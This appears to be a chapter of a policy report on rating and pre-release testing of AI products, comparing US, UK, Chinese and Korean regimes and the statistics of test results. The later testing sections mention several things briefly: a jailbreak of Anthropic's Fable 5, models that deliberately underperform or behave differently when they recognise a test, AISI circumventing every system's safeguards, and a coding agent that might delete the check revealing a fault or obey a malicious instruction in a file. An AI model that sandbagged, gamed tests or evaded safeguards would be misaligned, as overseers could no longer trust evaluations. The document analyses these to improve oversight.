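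A similar effect appears when one compares ratings with actual risk. Suppose an institute receives 10,000 deliverables, of which 500 are high-risk, and its raters are right about 90% of the high-risk deliverables and 90% of the rest. They send 450 of the high-risk deliverables to testing and let 50 go direct. They also wrongly send 950 of the other 9,500 to testing. Testing therefore receives 1,400 deliverables, only about a third of which are high-risk.

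In general, if N is the number of deliverables, p the share that are high-risk, s the share of high-risk ones the rater catches and c the share of the others it correctly clears, the number sent to testing is

N × [p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − c)].

The table varies these invented figures, always for 10,000 deliverables.

| Truly high-risk | High-risk caught | Others cleared | Sent to testing | Of these, truly high-risk | High-risk sent direct |
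|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 90% | 90% | 1,400 | 450 (32%) | 50 |
| 500 | 90% | 99% | 545 | 450 (83%) | 50 |
| 500 | 99% | 90% | 1,445 | 495 (34%) | 5 |
| 100 | 90% | 90% | 1,080 | 90 (8%) | 10 |
| 2,500 | 90% | 90% | 3,000 | 2,250 (75%) | 250 |
| 500 | 60% | 98% | 490 | 300 (61%) | 200 |

An institute can shorten its queue most by getting better at recognising harmless products, because there are so many of them. Raising the share of harmless products it recognises from 90% to 99% cuts the number of tests by more than half, but the same 50 dangerous deliverables still go direct. Reducing that number requires raters to get better at recognising dangerous products, which barely changes the length of the queue.

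The last row is the most worrying because 200 high-risk products go straight to consumers. It could describe producers who rate themselves and understate the risk when they can. They send 490 deliverables to testing, close to the 500 that should go, so an official who looked only at the total would think the system was working well.

The automated rater in the appliedAI Institute's study would do well by comparison. It wrongly labelled 55 of the 417 other startups as high-risk, or 13%. At that rate it would send about 1,750 of the 10,000 deliverables to testing, including all 500 that belong there. The rater missed none of the 142 high-risk startups, but by a common statistical rule its true miss rate could still be as high as 3/142, about 2%, which would mean up to ten high-risk deliverables going direct. These figures assume that the reviewers were right and that producers describe their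 products honestly.

Random audits would catch few of the wrong low ratings. In the first row, 50 of the 8,600 low ratings are wrong, or about one in 172, so an auditor who checked 100 at random would find no errors more than half the time. It would be better to concentrate on products near the boundary, such as those whose makers claim an exemption in hiring or health, and on producers whose low ratings have often turned out to be wrong.

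### Rating again after a change

A correct rating can become wrong when an update, a new tool or a new customer changes the risk. The appliedAI Institute's reviewers found several products whose tier depended on such details. Software that predicts machine failures may be low-risk in an ordinary factory but high-risk in a wind turbine that supplies the power grid. A program that plans shifts from expected customer numbers may be low-risk but can become high-risk if it starts to use individual employees' characteristics.

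EU law requires a new conformity assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk system, even if it stays with its current user. This closes part of the gap in Marcus's process, where the clinic could connect its triage assistant to the appointment system without triggering a new rating. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the producer planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. That exception avoids a new assessment each time the system learns, but it also gives producers a reason to describe future changes broadly.

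A company that puts a product to a new use may lack the information it needs to rate the risk. Suppose a company buys a low-risk document reader and turns it into a tool for screening job applicants. In the EU, that company legally becomes the producer and has to meet the high-risk requirements. Under the 2026 amendments, the original producer must disclose known limitations and provide technical documentation and access for testing. But it has no such duty if it clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. Producers will probably add that condition to their contracts routinely, and the next company will then have to rate a product it cannot fully inspect.

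The postponed start creates another reason not to change a product. A high-risk system already on the EU market when the rules begin does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Selling one unit before the deadline also exempts later units of the same model. A producer of hiring software could release it in November 2027 and then avoid major improvements, including ones that would make it safer.

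Caputo and colleagues recommend rating advanced models at fixed points, from before training, when the rater has only a forecast of the model's abilities, until after release. Regular ratings make gradual change harder to overlook, but each one is another chance for error. If a rater rates a high-risk product correctly 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the chance that the product gets at least one low rating in 12 monthly reviews is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. If any low rating allowed a switch to direct delivery, a producer could wait for a mistaken one. An institute could prevent this by keeping the earlier rating in place until the producer shows what change made the product safer.

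## The government body that decides the route

A risk rating has little effect unless the body that issues it can make producers act on it. If an institute rated the triage assistant high-risk and the producer refused to submit it for testing, the institute could keep it out of the clinic only if the law gave it that power. To rate the assistant well, the institute would also need access to the product and the producer's test results, and staff who understand both medicine and machine learning. It would also need some independence, so that it could keep the rating under pressure from the producer or a minister.

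Marcus chose an institute with no legal power over producers. The American and British institutes have since gained early access to many advanced models and learned a good deal about testing them. But neither can order a company to submit a product or postpone a release.

### The American institute

Congress never authorised or funded the US AI Safety Institute, as Rob Reich explained in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025). Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, worked at the institute from April 2024 to January 2025. He said it ran on "couch change", meaning money left over in the Commerce Department's budget. He guessed that one of his main qualifications was that Stanford had lent him to the government at no cost.

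No statute backed the institute, so it depended on cooperation. In 2023, the Biden administration negotiated voluntary commitments under which AI companies let the government test new models before release. The institute designed and ran those tests, mainly for national security risks such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves without human help. Reich thought the companies had good reasons to agree. They could say that they were not the only ones evaluating their models, and government tests might help protect them from liability after a disaster.

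He also worried that people would mistake the tests for a seal of approval. Staff repeatedly said they were "not a safety certification agency", because they tested for a few specific dangers and did not assess ordinary uses. A model can pass every test for weapons knowledge and still put a heart attack patient at the back of the queue, so Marcus's certificate would need a body with much broader knowledge.

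NIST also signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, the agreements left out some frontier companies and did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside NIST and became the industry's main point of contact for government testing, with an emphasis on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also evaluates foreign models, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Developers can voluntarily submit models to CAISI before release. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026)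 put CAISI's budget at $15 million, which he considered too little for systematic testing.

The draft Great American AI Act would establish CAISI in law. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. That annual funding would be more than six times CAISI's present budget. CAISI would evaluate AI systems and license private assessors, but its guidelines and standards would be voluntary. Sexton pointed out that the draft does not require anyone to decide before a model's public release whether to block it. CAISI would therefore still not have the role Marcus had in mind.

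### The British institute

When the British government introduced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it said that the institute would not designate any system as "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions. A developer that launched a dangerous model after government testing would therefore still be responsible for the launch. In February 2025, the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and gave it a stronger focus on crime and national security.

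AISI now has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which share frontier models with it before deployment. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says AISI has evaluated more than 30 frontier models. In 2026, Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, and AISI was the only non-American body with access to assess its safety. Within a week, AISI publicly warned that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure.

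The best evidence for the voluntary approach comes from OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and CEPA reports that all were fixed before the launch. This is close to the repair loop in Marcus's process, and it worked without a law or a certificate. But OpenAI had strong reasons to fix faults of that kind. The case is weaker evidence of what would happen if a developer disputed a finding, or if a repair would delay an important launch by three months, and AISI could not force the developer to wait.

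In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee set out ten gaps in British AI policy in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They include the lack of statutory powers for access to models, independent verification of companies' safety claims and a power to stop. In early December, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that most frontier development takes place in the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it acted alone.

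Reynolds has a point about frontier models. A British law could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but an American company could respond by launching there late or not at all. His argument is weaker for applications, because a firm that makes triage software for British hospitals can't easily abandon its main customers. The argument doesn't help the American government either, since so many of the leading developers are American.

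### Executive Order 14409

Mythos also changed the debate in Washington. Trump administration officials had dismissed concerns about national security risks from AI for months. Bullock called the shift after April 2026 "remarkable" in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), a commentary on the draft Great American AI Act. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order is the nearest American counterpart to Marcus's process because a government body rates a model before release and the rating affects what can happen next.

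The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's classified networks, makes the central decision under the order. Officials develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director then consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others, and sets the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The order does not make entirely clear who applies the threshold to a particular model, but presumably the NSA does that too.

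Participation is voluntary for developers. Suppose a company plans to give a new model to a group of banks on October 1. It can first ask the government whether the order covers the model. If it does, the company can let officials examine the model from September 1, because the order allows up to 30 days of access before release to "other trusted partners". The company and the government choose those partners together. They might include operators of power grids or hospitals, who could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software before criminals get access to the model. The public launch comes later, and the order sets no conditions for it.

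The order does not mention CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, lead the work, while the director of NIST has a consultative role through the Commerce Secretary. This makes sense for cyber risks, because the NSA probably knows more about breaking into computers than any other part of the government. But an intelligence agency is an odd choice to issue ratings that the public should be able to check.

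The order would miss most of what Marcus considered high-risk. The NSA would never review the triage assistant, because its danger is bad medical advice. A model that could help someone make a biological virus, but was poor at hacking, would also fall below the threshold. The order might cover the foundation model inside the coding agent, but it does not provide for testing the finished agent with its tools and permissions.

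There is also no certificate. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so even the developer may not learn everything the officials found. A hospital that buys software built on the model would have no way of knowing whether the government had tested the model or whether the developer had fixed any problems.

The Congressional Research Service identified several further weaknesses. Major developers could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks. The order relies on existing budgets. It would also have the government collect sensitive details about powerful models in its own computer systems, which could attract the hackers the order is meant to stop.

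### How voluntary the American system is

Section 3(c) of the order, the clause against mandatory licensing, does not limit the government's powers under other laws. Officials used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

On June 12, the government issued an export control directive against Anthropic's model Fable 5. Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, but the effect here was to suspend access to the model worldwide. According to Sexton, another company had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and had alerted officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or what had changed to make the model safe.

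Sexton noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but received very different treatment. He suspected that Anthropic's poor relations with the Department of War may have contributed, though he did not prove it. Even unproven, the suspicion is damaging, because a company that thinks its political relationships affect how its models are treated may join a "voluntary" programme to stay on good terms with officials, and its customers can't tell whether a suspended model was more dangerous than competing models.

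Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reports that by late June OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models for review, and the White House was pressing Meta to do the same. High participation does not show whether companies value the tests, fear the consequences of refusing, or both.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework on August 1. The White House announced this two days later without disclosing the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using it, Wang reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). It previewed the text to selected technology companies. According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), this mostly left out smaller and open-source developers.

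Little is known about how officials have used it. In late August, a senior official said the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models, but the agency's deputy director did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). If the NSA got this access, it would see far more than the models above its threshold. That could make the ratings more accurate, since developers would no longer decide which models to ask about. It would also give an intelligence agency early knowledge of most of the industry's products.

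The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) described the arrangement as de facto licensing in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*. He asked which models the framework covered, who had access to the text and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a great deal to Britain because the US government has reportedly asked developers to let American agencies test new models before AISI does. If that became a rule, AISI could lose weeks of testing time before a launch, and it would have no legal right to reclaim them.

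There are some good reasons for secrecy. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and foreign governments might learn from a published threshold what the NSA considers dangerous. But these reasons apply only to the questions and the threshold. Officials could keep those secret and still publish who can apply, how long each step takes, what happens to confidential information and how a developer can challenge a decision.

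Secrecy also gives an advantage to the companies that have seen the text. They can plan their launches around the review and prepare the right documents, while a small developer has to guess. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right sent a letter asking the White House to publish the framework. Many supporters of stronger regulation share their complaint, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the two groups that led the letter, which also wants binding federal standards.

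In October, the White House announced another body, a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). This put a second intelligence official in a leading role on AI.

### State procedures in China and South Korea

China has a requirement before launch, but it covers quite different risks. Since August 2023, interim measures have required a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, for any public-facing generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, officials have applied this to public chatbots generally.

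The producer can carry out the security assessment itself or hire an outside assessor. Technical requirements from 2024 specify a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The assessor draws at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. The last rule is sensible, because a chatbot could otherwise pass by refusing almost everything. The questions cover discrimination and privacy, but also political content that the Chinese state wants to suppress.

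The producer then submits its documents to the regulator's provincial office, and officials can test the service before the filing goes through. The regulator publishes a list of services that have completed the process. An application built on a model already on the list can use a simpler local registration, and must display the model's name and filing number. This is a practical way to handle a long chain of deliverables, because officials examine the model once and track the products that use it.

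Officially this is a filing rather than a licence, but a company can't lawfully offer a covered service to the public without it. The measures exempt systems that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. A coding agent used only by a bank's own programmers would probably be exempt. The recipe chatbot in a supermarket's shopping app would probably need at least a registration. Marcus would have regulated the coding agent more strictly than the chatbot.

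South Korea's procedure is closer to Marcus's rating step. Under its AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, a company must consider in advance whether its system is "high-impact". The category covers systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or rights in listed fields such as healthcare, energy, hiring and lending. A company that is unsure can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm whether its system qualifies, and the ministry can consult a committee of experts.

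A company that supplies a high-impact system has duties such as risk management, human oversight and record-keeping. It must try to get the system tested or certified beforehand, but it can still supply the system without a certificate. Government bodies give preference to certified products when they buy high-impact AI, so producers have a commercial reason to seek a certificate, much like the voluntary route in Marcus's process. The government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines, so there is little evidence yet about how well the law works.

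The Korean ministry can help a company that is unsure whether its product is high-impact. For example, the maker of a program that plans hospital shifts could find out whether the program counts as healthcare before spending money on compliance. But a company that suspects its product is high-impact has a reason not to ask. Marcus avoided this problem in his fuller version by having the institute rate everything, though that would give it much more work.

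| Scheme | What it covers | Who decides the rating | Must the producer wait for approval? | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus's fuller version | Every deliverable | The safety institute | Yes, if high-risk | A certificate |
| US order | Models with advanced cyber capabilities | The NSA director | No | Nothing required |
| UK institute | Models that developers share | Nobody; it tests without rating | No | Some evaluations |
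| China | Generative AI services for the public | The regulator, from the producer's assessment | In effect, yes | A list of filed services |
| South Korea | AI in listed sensitive fields | The producer, or the ministry on request | No | A notice that the product uses AI |

Of the four governments in the table, only China requires something close to approval before launch. China has shown that a state can run such a system for a large industry, but not that the system makes AI safer. The pass marks are based on how a chatbot answers questions, and much of the testing serves censorship. South Korea considers a broader range of harms but lets the producer control delivery.

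### The case for compulsory testing

Sexton proposed requiring the most powerful models to pass a government-backed review before release and keeping any that fail off the market. He compared these models with cars, medicines and nuclear technology. His main complaint about the voluntary system was that a company can leave at any time. A developer could cooperate for years and then withdraw just before releasing its most dangerous model.

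He said the Fable 5 directive had shown that the government already had a veto, so he was not seeking to give it a new one. He thought a law would make officials use that veto more predictably. They would have to judge every frontier model by the same standards, publish as much of the evaluation as practicable, set a time limit on decisions, and make them reversible where possible. CAISI or licensed private assessors could conduct the review.

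Sexton acknowledged weaknesses in the CAISI route. Government agencies can be much slower than the companies they regulate, and a future president could block a model for political reasons. The second danger is especially hard to remove because, even if a law sets criteria for decisions and lets companies appeal to a court, a presidential appointee may still decide what counts as safe enough. Britain has reduced this problem by giving AISI no decision-making power.

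*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned paper from 2026, sets out a different plan. Within six months, NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly define AI hazard levels and the safeguards required at each. The levels would be modelled on the categories the United States already uses for nuclear facilities and on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. They would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, which means AI systems acting in ways people can't stop.

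Federal examiners would then work inside the leading AI companies, with full access to their buildings and models, and check the safeguards while a model was still in development. Bank examiners already work in a similar way. A permanent team would learn much more than officials who see a finished model for 30 days, but it might also grow too close to the people it works with, as sometimes happens in banking.

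The hazard levels closely resemble Marcus's tiers, and joint standards would bring in more expertise than one small institute could have. However, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) is less strict about release than its language suggests. It explicitly requires independent testing before deployment only for AI in high-risk military and intelligence missions. For other advanced models, examiners would review the safeguards, but the paper does not specify what happens if they find the safeguards inadequate just before a launch.

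Some large companies now support compulsory oversight as well. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) argues that government testing before release should be mandatory for models at the "true frontier". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to carry out evaluations before deployment, though this wording leaves open whether developers would have to submit to them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, Anthropic has proposed a bill under which the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model. The bill would apply only when at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake.

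Support from producers is useful evidence that they think they could tolerate such rules, but weaker evidence that the rules would be good for everyone else. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford a department to deal with government testers, and may not mind if a smaller competitor can't. Microsoft's proposal limits this danger by requiring tests only at the frontier, where there are few small companies. The danger would be much greater under Marcus's process, which also covers hobbyists.

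### The case against, and the replies

The Trump administration's main argument is that heavy regulation would hold back American AI. In the first section of the June order, Trump credited the country's lead partly to its refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office, says the administration has also argued that heavy restrictions could harm competitiveness. On this view, the voluntary system avoids the permanent bureaucracy a licence would bring, and still gives officials most of the information they need because companies also want to prevent a disaster.

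Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, gave the popular reply that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", which assumes that the brakes work and that the driver controls them. A better reply is that uncertainty also hurts companies. A directive that followed no published standard left Anthropic unable to offer Fable 5 anywhere in the world. A company can plan around a known test more easily than around a telephone call between a competitor and the White House. The administration could answer that one emergency order costs less than testing every model for years. Without figures for either, it is hard to say who is right.

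The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on the proposal *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, raised the more technical objection that there are no agreed methods for measuring the dangers the tests are supposed to catch, including loss of control and even cyber and biological capabilities. Under the proposal, CAISI would develop the methods later with the companies being measured. Congress might also override state AI laws at once, leaving nothing in force until the federal tests were ready.

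This objection counts against passing a detailed law quickly, and it applies even more strongly to Marcus's process, which needs tests for medicine, finance, law and much else. But it does not rule out starting with the risks testers understand best. In an August 2026 plan, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposed that the government set binding standards and revise them repeatedly, using industry practice and its own technical analysis. Government examiners would check compliance first. Accredited private assessors would join them only once there was a market for assessors that could resist control by the companies being assessed.

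It is also unclear how much proof developers should have to give. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country should not accept the results of AI entirely on "institutional faith" when it could ask for verifiable evidence. The same principle applies to the government, because a secret review gives the public no evidence. The public has to trust the NSA instead of the developer, which may be an improvement.

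The case for compulsory testing seems fairly strong for a small number of frontier models, because the possible harm is large, only a few companies would have to comply, and the government already intervenes when it is alarmed. The case for extending the same power to every high-risk deliverable is much weaker. Sexton's argument and most of the unsigned paper concern catastrophes, so neither gives much reason to have a central AI institute approve triage software when a medical regulator that knows more about medicine could do it. Marcus's process might work better if the institute handled the frontier models and sent other products to the regulators that already know their fields.

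### The position in December 2026

Several senators have moved towards mandatory AI safety rules. Senate negotiators discussed a draft that would override state AI laws, create a duty of care for AI companies, and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In early September, senators from both parties were thought to be as little as a week from introducing an AI safety bill (Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, 2026).

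People who otherwise agree differ over state laws. In a letter that ARI (2026) published in September, a coalition including Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked the Senate to set binding government standards, require independent audits, and preserve states' right to go further. Bullock considered the draft Great American AI Act the best federal proposal so far on frontier safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws.

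Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Senate Democrats were soon debating how to pass AI rules quickly, and one senator suggested a special committee (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026). But Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, so a compulsory testing law will need substantial Republican support unless Trump changes his mind.

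## What external testing can and cannot show

Even a government with full power to hold back a product would need to know how to test it and which results count as a pass. Marcus proposed three testing methods for different levels of risk but set no pass mark for any of them. Setting one is difficult because testing can prove that a fault exists, but finding none doesn't prove that the system is safe, since the testers may have looked in the wrong places.

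### Question sets, experts and simulations

Marcus proposed testing generic applications, such as the recipe chatbot, with fixed sets of questions. The tester puts each question to the system, and a person or another language model compares the answer with a reference answer or with a rubric listing what a good answer must contain. The result is a score, such as the share of questions about allergies that the chatbot answers safely. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat, as long as the questions stay secret.

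A test score means little without a comparison. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on tests with more than 280 open-ended questions each in biology and chemistry. Human experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, so the typical expert would have failed with a pass mark of 60%. When the questions measure dangerous knowledge, a high score is also a reason for concern. China's filing rules set a fixed pass mark, but a rude answer counts as much as a dangerous one.

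For specialised advice, Marcus wanted human experts to work with a testing model trained in their field. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes two ways its experts probe a model. They either work through a defined scenario, such as the steps of a particular crime, or start with a broad goal like "make a lot of money" and see how far the model gets.

The best pass marks for expert tests are based on practical consequences. AISI grades a model's instructions for a laboratory experiment on a ten-point scale, where any score below five means the instructions lack something essential and would not work. The institute had people try some of the instructions in a real laboratory to check the scale. For the triage assistant, doctors could define a serious error as any ranking that would delay urgent treatment beyond a set number of minutes.

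Expert testing takes so much work that AISI usually tests each scenario only once. A single failure proves that a fault exists but reveals almost nothing about how often it occurs. Marcus's testing model could help by repeating a scenario in hundreds of wordings, as long as the experts checked a sample of its grading.

Another option is to compare people who have the system with people who don't. AISI found that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. The same design would suit the triage assistant. If the assistant misplaces one urgent patient in 200 and nurses working alone misplace one in 100, a rule that allows no errors would keep a useful product out of the clinic.

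Marcus proposed simulations or sandboxes for testing systems that change their environment. In these tests, the tester gives the system a task and some tools, then checks both the outcome and the steps it took. A common format in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which an agent has to find a piece of data hidden on a target computer. A program can score the result because the agent either has the data or doesn't.

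That kind of score can mislead. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that such challenges are often too simple and too unlike real networks, and rarely include the monitoring a defender would use. AISI therefore builds larger simulated networks with several operating systems and defensive software. A good pass rule for the coding agent would also cover how it repairs the program. The agent should not delete the check that reveals the fault, use the fake passwords or obey the malicious instruction in the file.

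### The statistics of a clean result

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of uses. The chance that it completes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the triage assistant handles 3,000 patient messages without a serious error, its true error rate could be as high as 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Over ten million uses, that would mean 10,000 serious errors. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 trials are too few to show that.

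| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If testers write 30 patient messages and reword each one 100 times, they have 3,000 messages but perhaps little more evidence than 30 would give. The calculation also assumes that graders notice every failure. If graders miss a fifth of failures, the upper bound after 3,000 trials with no recorded failures rises from 0.1% to 0.125%.

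Marcus's repair loop is also a problem because it gives a producer many chances to pass. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure by luck. If the producer's repairs did not lower that rate and the testers ran 3,000 new trials each time, the system would have about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. Reusing the old messages would be worse, since the producer may have trained the system on them.

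The trials must also resemble real use, but random trials do not resemble hostile use. An attacker searches for wording that works and then uses it repeatedly. A weakness that affects one ordinary prompt in a hundred million would almost certainly not appear in 3,000 random trials, but someone who knew the right wording could trigger it every time.

The bound does not hold when conditions change, even if nobody is trying to make the system fail. The clinic might start using the triage assistant during a flu epidemic, or for patients who write in another language. If only 30 of the 3,000 test messages were in Spanish, the upper bound on the failure rate for Spanish-speaking patients would be about 10%, compared with 0.1% overall. A certificate based on an overall failure rate could therefore be issued despite serious risks to a small group.

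### Certifying a failure rate

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, proposed a certificate with an explicit limit on failures. They observed that the main AI laws and frameworks require developers to control risk but do not give a number for how much is acceptable. Their procedure has two stages:

1. A public authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of conditions in which the limit applies, ε.
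2. The developer tests the system in those conditions and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The system earns the certificate only if that bound is no higher than δ.

This division would improve Marcus's process because testers would know when to stop the repair loop, and the developer would no longer decide how many missed heart attacks are acceptable. Levy and Perl compared the authority's choice to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in exchange for mobility. The tests do not require access to a model's inner workings, so an outside organisation could repeat them.

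The statistical tool RoMA takes one input and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the confidence score the system gives its most likely wrong answer. It then fits a bell curve to these scores to estimate the chance of a failure. An extended version, gRoMA, repeats this for many inputs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

Levy and Perl illustrated the procedure with a car's automatic emergency brake, which uses a camera to detect pedestrians. They borrowed a limit from aviation of one failure in a billion operating hours. They then chose three conditions that could confuse the camera: glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise from an ageing sensor. The authority would weight each condition by how often it occurs, and the total would have to satisfy

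Σ (weight of condition × probability of failure in it) ≤ δ.

If the system failed, the developer could find the cause, such as glare from a particular angle, and retrain the system. But Levy and Perl did not test a real braking system or report a measured failure rate. They described the case as a proof of concept and left a full trial for later work.

The limit they chose would be extremely hard to verify. For their margin of error they used Hoeffding's inequality, which makes few assumptions about the data but is very cautious. With 99% confidence and δ of one in a billion, the standard formula requires

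*n* = ln(100) / (2δ²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

images, even if the estimated failure rate for every image is zero. A computer that processed a billion images a second would need more than 70 years. Counting clean trials, as in the 3/*n* rule, would take about 4.6 billion trials at the same confidence. A regulator would also have to convert a limit per hour into one per image, because a camera takes many images each second.

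The method does not transfer easily to language models. When researchers tested it by adding random typing errors to text, the confidence figures often did not fit a bell curve, so the formal guarantee no longer applied. An exact check showed that the estimates were still close to the truth, with one at 94.44% against a true figure of 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points hardly matters for a system that is right 94% of the time, but it is more than a million times larger than a failure rate of one in a billion. Levy and Perl reported better results from replacing words with others of similar meaning.

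Language models also produce a much wider range of outputs than the braking system, which has to decide whether a pedestrian is there. A chatbot can give a bad answer in many ways, and somebody has to judge each answer. The method might suit a triage assistant that only assigns each patient one of five levels of urgency. It would be much harder to apply to a coding agent that takes hundreds of steps. Levy and Perl also excluded hostile attacks and conditions outside ε, so the certificate would not cover the two situations in which the 3/*n* rule fails.

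The two-stage division is more useful than the specific mathematics. A health regulator could set a limit of one serious error in 10,000 triage decisions and require 30,000 independent trials without a serious error. Those trials would be expensive but possible, and the clinic would know what the certificate meant.

### What evaluators have learned

AISI was more cautious in 2024, when it considered the science "too nascent" for independent tests to certify that a frontier model is safe. Tests for dangerous abilities are a particular problem because they set only a lower bound on what a model can do, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) also explains. A safety certificate requires an upper bound, which is much harder to establish.

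The choice of tools can greatly affect test results. On a public set of software engineering tasks, AISI found that adding the best outside software to a model raised the average success rate by almost 40% in late 2024, although the gap has since narrowed. A tester who examined the model alone would have underestimated what customers could do with it. By December 2025, AISI had also found that some models could deliberately underperform when told to, though it had no evidence of models doing so unprompted. Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently than in ordinary use.

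To find a model's full abilities, AISI wants access to both the version the public will use and one that does not refuse harmful requests. It also wants to switch off safeguards, fine-tune the model and talk to the company's own testers. A company can refuse any of this because AISI depends on goodwill. Kelly (2026) reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but they consider its way of working under threat.

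Time is another constraint. AISI's 2024 plan had three levels of testing, with worrying results at one level leading to the next. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. Tests with some manual work take another week or two, and full expert testing can take several weeks. Testing a model at all three levels could easily take longer than the 30 days of early access under the American order. AISI saves time by writing its methods and a draft report before it receives the model. It has also considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar version, but nobody has settled how similar that version must be.

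By late 2025, AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, which is awkward for certification. But the work required had grown, which is encouraging. When experts tested two models released six months apart, they needed 40 times as long on the later model to find a general way to get help with biological misuse.

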